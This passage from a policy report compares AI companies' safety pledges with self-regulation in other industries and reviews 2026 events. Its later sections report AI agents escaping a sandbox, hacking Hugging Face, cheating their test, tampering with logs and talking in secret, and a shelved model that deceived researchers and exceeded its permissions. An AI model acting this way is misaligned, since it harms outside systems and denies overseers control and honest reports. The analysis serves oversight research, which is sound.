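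Nobody could repeat the study on AI companies, though. King and Lenox needed hundreds of companies that hadn't joined the programme and official emissions records going back to before it started. About a dozen AI companies have frameworks, few comparable companies lack one, and there is no agreed unit for the harm or risk that a model creates. Counting accidents wouldn't provide a usable measure, because the accidents that frameworks are mainly meant to prevent haven't happened.

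### Which promises companies keep

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Those that had were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

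A plausible reason that inspections help while threats don't is that a company that expects inspectors every year benefits from finding its faults before they do. A company that signs a promise to escape a particular penalty has already got what it wanted. However, the study is observational, and companies that volunteered without a threat may have been better run to begin with.

This finding complicates the theory that companies make promises to forestall regulation. If it applies to AI, promises made under the threat of a law need the most monitoring afterwards. It may not apply fully, because a threat to punish one factory is different from a threat to pass a law for a whole industry.

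The result for sites with poor records is also awkward for governments, because voluntary commitments seem to work best for the companies that outsiders worry about least. In Clean Air Act enforcement, regulators could use a site's past violations to decide how far to trust it. Most AI safety laws are too new to have produced such a record, and how a developer handled earlier models is only weak evidence of how it will handle a much more capable one.

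### Changing who pays the auditor

Outside auditors can address the problem of companies grading themselves, but an auditor who depends on the company for work may have little reason to report bad news. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had this problem for years.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Plants choose and pay their own auditors. Audit teams must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor can lose its certification for an inaccurate report. Despite these safeguards, a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), much less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry lost a court case in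 which it argued that the requirement should be struck down because the regulator never followed up on the reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system, run with the regulator. The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

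Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. In the first year, the fee was a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

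Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not know anyone would check. The results were especially bad for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up readings that would pass without attracting attention.

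Across all the pollutants, the new system made a large difference.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Readings within the limit when the colleges measured | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
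| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | At most 66% | At most 92% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it, on the generous assumption that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. Under the old system, a regulator who hadn't seen the audit result could give a reading a 56% chance of being within the limit, and a favourable audit raised that only to about 66%. Under the new system, a favourable audit raised the chance from 62% to about 92%. As in the invented example of AI developers reviewing themselves, a pass becomes informative when those who should fail often do.

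The same audit firms reported more honestly when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant, so better auditors don't explain the change. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. Some false reporting continued, however. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

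Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. That makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

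Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. Repeat readings do little if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor. Random assignment won't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Non-randomized evidence suggests that the second-year bonuses improved accuracy further.

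An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotating auditors and threatening to remove their accreditation won't be enough. Paying evaluators centrally and checking their work at random would be more promising, and neither requires much knowledge of AI.

Other parts of the trial's design would be harder to copy in AI. The trial had hundreds of plants and at least 34 audit firms in each year. AI has far fewer developers to audit, and few outside organisations can seriously test a model for weapons risks. If evaluators were drawn at random from a pool of two or three, a developer could still guess who was coming and learn what each one tends to look for.

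Measurement is an even bigger obstacle. Two people measuring smoke from the same chimney with the same instruments can expect similar results. But two teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may choose different tasks, or one may be better at drawing out the model's full abilities. A gap between their results doesn't prove that either was dishonest, so it would be risky to tie an evaluator's pay to agreement with a second team. Timing is also a problem, because Gujarat's auditors had until the following February to report on a year's visits, and by then an AI developer could have replaced its model more than once.

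Plant owners in Gujarat also had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator could close their plants. If no one can act on the results, a more accurate audit of an AI developer might inform outsiders without changing what the developer does.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best-known example of successful self-regulation. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn at industry meetings how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

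Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox drew on his work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Above all, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could punish an operator that ignored INPO. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC could then do its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

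Operators had a financial reason to care about one another's plants as well. Under US law, they must all contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than the plant's insurance covers. An accident anywhere could also turn the public against every reactor in the country.

INPO fits the pattern in the Tuck School of Business's account of King's research. Effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. They also give members a way to discuss problems and revise the rules.

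Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO had already criticised the plant's management but had not got the problems fixed. It is also hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the industry's better safety record. Every operator belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

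Like nuclear power, AI has few leading companies, and an accident at one could hurt them all. Expert staff from one developer could probably judge another's tests better than most officials could. But AI developers compete directly, so a visiting engineer could learn things worth a great deal of money to a rival, whereas utilities with regional monopolies could show one another their control rooms without losing customers. Confidential grades would also do little to help customers or lawmakers find out which developers are careful.

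AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. A reactor runs for decades, so INPO's inspectors can return to the same equipment and see whether the operator has fixed an old fault. They can also track measures such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. Inspectors visiting an AI developer might find a different model each time, with new abilities and no comparable measurements from earlier visits.

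The NRC's role would be harder to reproduce than the inspections. The US government can interrupt the sale of an AI model, as it did with its export-control directive to Anthropic in June 2026. That power is very different from the NRC's, which licenses every plant, keeps inspectors on site and can follow up on a bad grade. An AI version of INPO without such an agency behind it might look more like the original Responsible Care.

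### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Relying on a company can fail even when the regulator is powerful. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed roughly 1,500 such employees, while an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw their work.

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically based on the reading of a single sensor. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the plane's tail surface each time it switched on to about four times the original amount. The FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the change, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor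 readings set off the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

A US House committee found in 2020 that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew of problems and didn't pass them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

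The FAA also showed poor judgment. After the first crash, it estimated in one analysis that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. More honest reporting by Boeing would have helped, but the FAA also had to be willing to act on what it knew.

Delegation had existed for decades before the MAX, during which commercial flying became extremely safe, so the case is better evidence of how delegation can fail than of how often it does. It also shows how widely others can come to rely on one company's review. Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's certificate, which was based partly on work by Boeing's employees, and airlines and passengers relied on the regulators. After the second crash, China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, European regulators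 followed the next day, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March. The European regulator decided that the American approval was no longer enough and carried out its own review and test flights before clearing the plane in January 2021.

Some of these problems could easily occur in AI. Developers' reviewers judge their own employer's product, often close to a planned release date. A developer may also change a model after the most demanding tests, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS after an early assessment. In Anthropic's June review, for example, the weapons experts mostly worked with an earlier version of the model. A government that approves a model based on the developer's tests could pass the developer's mistakes on to other governments and to customers.

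The comparison has limits, because oversight of aviation was much more developed than oversight of AI is. The FAA had detailed safety standards, legal authority to refuse approval and several years to examine the plane. Investigators could use flight recorders to trace both crashes to the same software within months. An AI model can reach millions of users within days of its release, and investigators may struggle to tell whether it contributed to an attack or only repeated information the attacker already had. US developers also don't need a certificate like the FAA's to release a model, so in most cases the company itself makes the final decision.

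## Whether AI companies keep their safety promises

Developers make most release decisions themselves, so it matters a great deal whether they keep their safety promises. Academics have looked for public evidence that companies kept the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, has scored companies' safety frameworks on how much they commit the companies to do. The Future of Life Institute has asked a panel of experts to grade the companies' conduct more broadly. All three assessments relied mainly on information the companies chose to disclose.

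### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models in search of dangers (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on each model, research on harm to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

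*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. It assessed all 16 companies using only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, for 480 scores in all, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two researchers agreed on 76% of the scores, compared with about half expected by chance, given that roughly half of the final scores were a yes. The scoring therefore left a good deal to judgment.

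The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed less than six months before the evidence cutoff. One of the indicators for weight security illustrates why a score of 53% doesn't mean that the average company broke 47% of its promises.

The companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. Anthropic scored 1 because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had such a programme. Google scored 0 because Wang and colleagues found no clear indication that it had one covering Gemini, its main model. IBM also scored 0 because, although it sells this kind of protection to clients, it didn't clearly disclose that it used the protection for its own models. Google and IBM may well have had good programmes and chosen not to disclose them,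 since describing defences can help a thief. Anthropic's score shows only that the company wrote about a programme, and nobody outside the company checked whether the programme worked.

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to weight security. The average score is 17% in the paper's summary but 23% in its detailed results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis firm, which has a score of 0% in one place and 100% in the other. Both averages are low, but companies may protect their models better than they say.

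Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies got full marks if their models produced neither. Cohere, a Canadian developer of text models, earned 4 of its 13 points this way. Without those four indicators, its score falls from 43% to 35%.

The scores for public reporting are probably the best evidence of broken promises, because this was the only commitment in which companies promised to publish anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five got the point for reporting safety tests. A zero doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promise. IBM published safety tests but got no point because the tests left out chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and the commitment allowed companies to withhold results that would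 be irresponsible to publish. The September 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than the company's best existing one, so a company could argue that the promise didn't apply yet.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories also scored much higher than the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Testing that would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed, and the White House never asked for that information.

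### How much the frameworks promise

Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's study, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% (the framework never mentions it) to 100%. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. SaferAI took its standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

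SaferAI gave Anthropic 34% for the version of its policy then in force, OpenAI 33%, and Cohere the lowest score, 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI then combined the best score on each criterion into an imaginary framework, which scored 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise far more without inventing anything. The gap was widest in decision-making, where the imaginary framework scored 75% and the median company 20%. Board committees and risk officers are standard in banking, so AI companies could copy them. The imaginary framework scored only 39% in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

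The 54% figure may overstate how easy it is to improve. Companies outside the five leading developers had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company whose models aren't very capable can promise strict safeguards without expecting to need them. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a strong framework may still ignore it. Vague wording makes this hard to detect. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". If xAI kept a dangerous system running, an outsider couldn't show that it had broken its word, because "may" permits either choice and xAI decides which risks are unjustifiable.

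OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is much easier to check. A model crosses it if AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Outsiders don't have the records to measure this, but an auditor with access to OpenAI could. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework also gave a number, referring to AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 pace, but the third version refers only to "historical rates". If research were now moving at three times its 2020–2024 pace, the old wording would have made it hard to deny that the threshold had been crossed, while the new wording would let Google DeepMind argue either way.

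A company can make vague promises in good faith. Developers don't know which safeguards will work on future models, and a company that commits to a badly chosen number may end up following a rule that protects nobody. But it is also easier to catch a company breaking a clear promise, which matters more now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, so when it released Grok 4 without a model card, SaferAI could say it had broken that commitment. SaferAI could not have made this criticism if xAI had promised only to "consider" publishing its results.

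### What the expert panel graded

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators. These cover much more than written promises, including results on public safety tests, protection for whistleblowers, military work and lobbying. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts then gave grades from A to F. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

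The institute is an advocacy group and has a stake in the public taking AI's risks seriously. Two of its indicators reflect its own position more than a company's safety work: whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey. Some graders are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth group that lobbies for AI regulation, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

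This doesn't make the grades wrong. The institute chose graders without conflicts of interest and published the evidence it gave them, so readers can check the evidence behind a grade. A bigger problem is that each grader chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that every grader thought the company was mediocre or that they disagreed sharply.

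The table shows the scores of nine companies that appear in at least two of the three exercises.

| Company | Public proof of keeping White House commitments, end of 2024 | Strength of safety framework, 2025 | Panel's overall grade, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
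| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because they are based on different standards. The 83% is for the White House commitments, which were fairly modest, such as red-teaming and a bounty for people who report flaws. OpenAI could point to a document for most of them. The 33% is from SaferAI, which compared OpenAI's framework with what a nuclear operator would have to promise.

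The three rankings are similar, which is some reassurance that they aren't arbitrary, but they aren't fully independent. The institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's list of indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence. All three rankings also reward companies that publish a lot, so a secretive company would do badly whether its practices were excellent or terrible.

### How pledges to pause changed

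A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes passages from the companies' texts that support the institute's claim more strongly for some companies than for others.

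Anthropic is the clearest case of a company changing its safety promises. It used to present its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The third version, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. However, the old pledge already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk "would be small". Anthropic published a long explanation of the change, which SaferAI praised as an example of how to revise a framework openly.

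The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework gives outsiders less information for judging its safety practices. Unlike the second version, it lets the company justify a release by how much risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. It also replaces the names of three internal oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. However, the company also extended the framework to cover manipulation and models that work against their developers.

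OpenAI's framework still commits it to "halt further development" when a model reaches the most dangerous level and the safeguards aren't ready, but a clause also lets it judge its safeguards against what competitors do. Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already do the same damage, the promise wouldn't apply. This large gap was already in the text that SaferAI scored in 2025, before the panel graded Meta's pledge. Anthropic's pledge can therefore be called "dropped", but the other three companies' texts are better described as conditional.

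The panel could have added xAI to its list. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and in August it published a final framework without them. The draft had also committed xAI to telling the police immediately about a serious threat, but the final text says only that it "may" tell them. SaferAI points out that a company may change its public text without changing what it does internally. Still, it is hard for outsiders to trust limits that a company removes a month after its model exceeds them.

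The companies have a serious argument for tying their promises to what competitors do. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful developers still build the same dangerous capabilities, and the careful developer loses its influence. The Frontier Model Forum has made a version of this argument, warning that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when its rivals use weaker safeguards.

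When AI companies tie their safety standards to each other's models, they can all keep their promises while risk rises. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each promises never to release one more than 10% riskier than the other's latest. After ten more releases, the newest model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the first (1.1 multiplied by itself ten times), without either company doing anything an auditor could object to.

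Russell went further in his comment on the grades and said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The framework texts permit companies to release a risky model in some circumstances, but they don't set out a plan to do so.

A joint pause would avoid the problem, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support one under the right conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, those conditions include simultaneous, verifiable agreement by several companies in several countries, including the US and China. No company has offered to go first. Unlike the earlier pledges, the proposals don't name a company that is supposed to act, and they don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

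### The Hugging Face break-in

Two events at OpenAI in 2026 illustrate how a company behaves when its own staff find something worrying, which scores and framework texts can't show.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and turned off some safeguards to see their full abilities. The tests took place in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. In trying to complete the test, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in software there, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

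Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. In May an internal team noticed that agents were leaving one another messages in Artifactory, a tool for storing software, and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the same use of Artifactory for messages, but those on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI later conceded that some of the signals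 "could have triggered an earlier response".

The monitoring tool raised the alarm and staff found the cause, but they then made the wrong decision about whether to carry on. The important warning is easier to spot in hindsight. A release review has a date, a list of tests and a named person who has to approve the result, whereas on 27 June the decision fell to whoever was on call. OpenAI has since said that it will centralise and strengthen its incident response.

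The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. A company that reviews its models only before release would have had no reason to review this one. The Future of Life Institute had identified this weakness from evidence it collected before the attack, and advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before that use became widespread. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so in that respect it was monitoring customers' use of its models more closely than its own tests.

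OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

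The cheating matters for safety reviews in general because a developer that reads only the final score might think it had measured how well a model can hack, when it had partly measured how well the model can fool the scoring system. The investigators found this out by reading what the agents wrote, from a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. An outsider who saw only a published score could not have discovered it.

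OpenAI had the right to remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's own report before they published theirs. One reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong called the terms of access "extremely restrictive", and METR itself has since argued that investigators need much more access, including interviews with staff and the chance to run the models themselves (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The investigation was about the agents' behaviour, and the account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI.

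State officials may be able to get more evidence than METR did. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, so OpenAI can't set the terms as it could with METR.

Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. OpenAI published a detailed and embarrassing account, and its competitors might not have disclosed their own incidents if OpenAI had said less.

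None of the scoring exercises could have predicted the attack, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already found that measures to stop a model escaping its developer's control were the weakest of all the safeguards it scored. Their median score was 6%, and OpenAI had the best score in the industry, 30%. A company can keep every promise in its framework and still have an accident like this if the framework contains few commitments to prevent one.

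### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months after the attack, OpenAI held back a new model because of its internal review. The company had planned to launch the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 and expected it to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

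Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and one of how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The agents had shown much the same faults in July, when they left their sandbox and tried to alter the logs.

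OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch is good evidence that its review can stop a release. A careless company would have had strong reasons to release a model it had already built and scheduled. A scoring exercise based on documents can easily miss this kind of behaviour, since no framework score would have changed that day.

This decision is only limited evidence that AI companies keep their safety promises. OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month, so it still had a new product to sell and gave up only the improvement over Astra. It was also under unusual pressure. A month earlier it had published its account of the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama was investigating. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some work on its models and delayed an Astra release while it reconsidered its safety practices. The company might have made the same choice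 a year earlier, when fewer people were watching, but one decision made under scrutiny can't show whether it would have. Outside pressure may have helped here, as frequent inspections seemed to help American factories keep their promises under the Clean Air Act.

Outsiders also can't tell how much deception OpenAI would have tolerated if the old model had been worse, because Jain's explanation only compares the new model with the old one. Nor do they know how many earlier models only just passed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the cancellation, and OpenAI confirmed it. But if a company quietly delays a model and fixes it, or slightly lowers its standard to let the model through, there may be no announcement for a journalist to ask about.

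The two events suggest that OpenAI reviewed what reached customers more strictly than what happened during testing. This is roughly what to expect from a company that sells its models, because customers notice a deceptive product and may stop paying for it. But a company that decides not to release a model may still let staff use it internally, and the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was never for sale.

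## How the US federal government has received voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to control the risks of their own models and to hire outsiders to check that the controls work. Congress was considering bills that would have given some of this work to the government, but had passed none of them by early December.

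### What the six companies promised

The commitment fits on one page, followed by a page of signatures. Trump published it under the title "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI. The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), asks each company for four "layers of controls and audits":

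1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
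4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia. They also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the signatories agreed on the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Their absence could weaken the accord politically, because voluntary programmes in other industries reduced demand for a law most when nearly every company took part.

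In Stan's account, which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, the idea for the pact came from a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump "extracted" the pact from the companies, but that probably gives him too much credit.

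*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that some of the companies were already doing some of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, already had a board committee overseeing safety. Google DeepMind's latest framework is vague about who oversees safety, so a board committee with a defined job might change how it works. The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on audits and on who inside the company is responsible. But it sends the auditors' reports to the board and doesn't ask companies to publish anything, whereas the 2023 commitments promised public reports on each model.

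The promised audit has to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so it could set a low standard and pass. This makes the audit closer to a compliance review than to an independent judgment of whether a model is safe. It could still be useful. OpenAI intended its test environment to have no internet access, so an auditor who tested that control before July might have found the weakness that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But if OpenAI had decided that a weaker environment was good enough, the auditor would have had no reason to object.

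### "Morally binding"

The accord contains no penalties. Johnson described it to reporters as a statement of "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police one another because their businesses were at stake.

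Companies have some reason to police one another, because an accident at one could lead to new rules for them all. But the nuclear industry's system of mutual inspection had the backing of a federal agency that could close a plant. The accord gives no agency a comparable role and doesn't provide for the companies to inspect one another. A company would learn that a rival had neglected its controls only if the rival, its auditor or a whistleblower disclosed it, or after something had gone wrong.

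Breaking a promise may still carry legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a promise that a company never meant to keep might count as deception. But when Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he didn't mention the FTC.

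In the accord, the companies say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they will carry out the steps regardless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

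### Deadlines for the winter

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would watch over the companies. Five days later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and including the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The accord had set no dates, but the task force met the six signatories on 3 December and they agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

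| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap showing how and when it will introduce technical controls |
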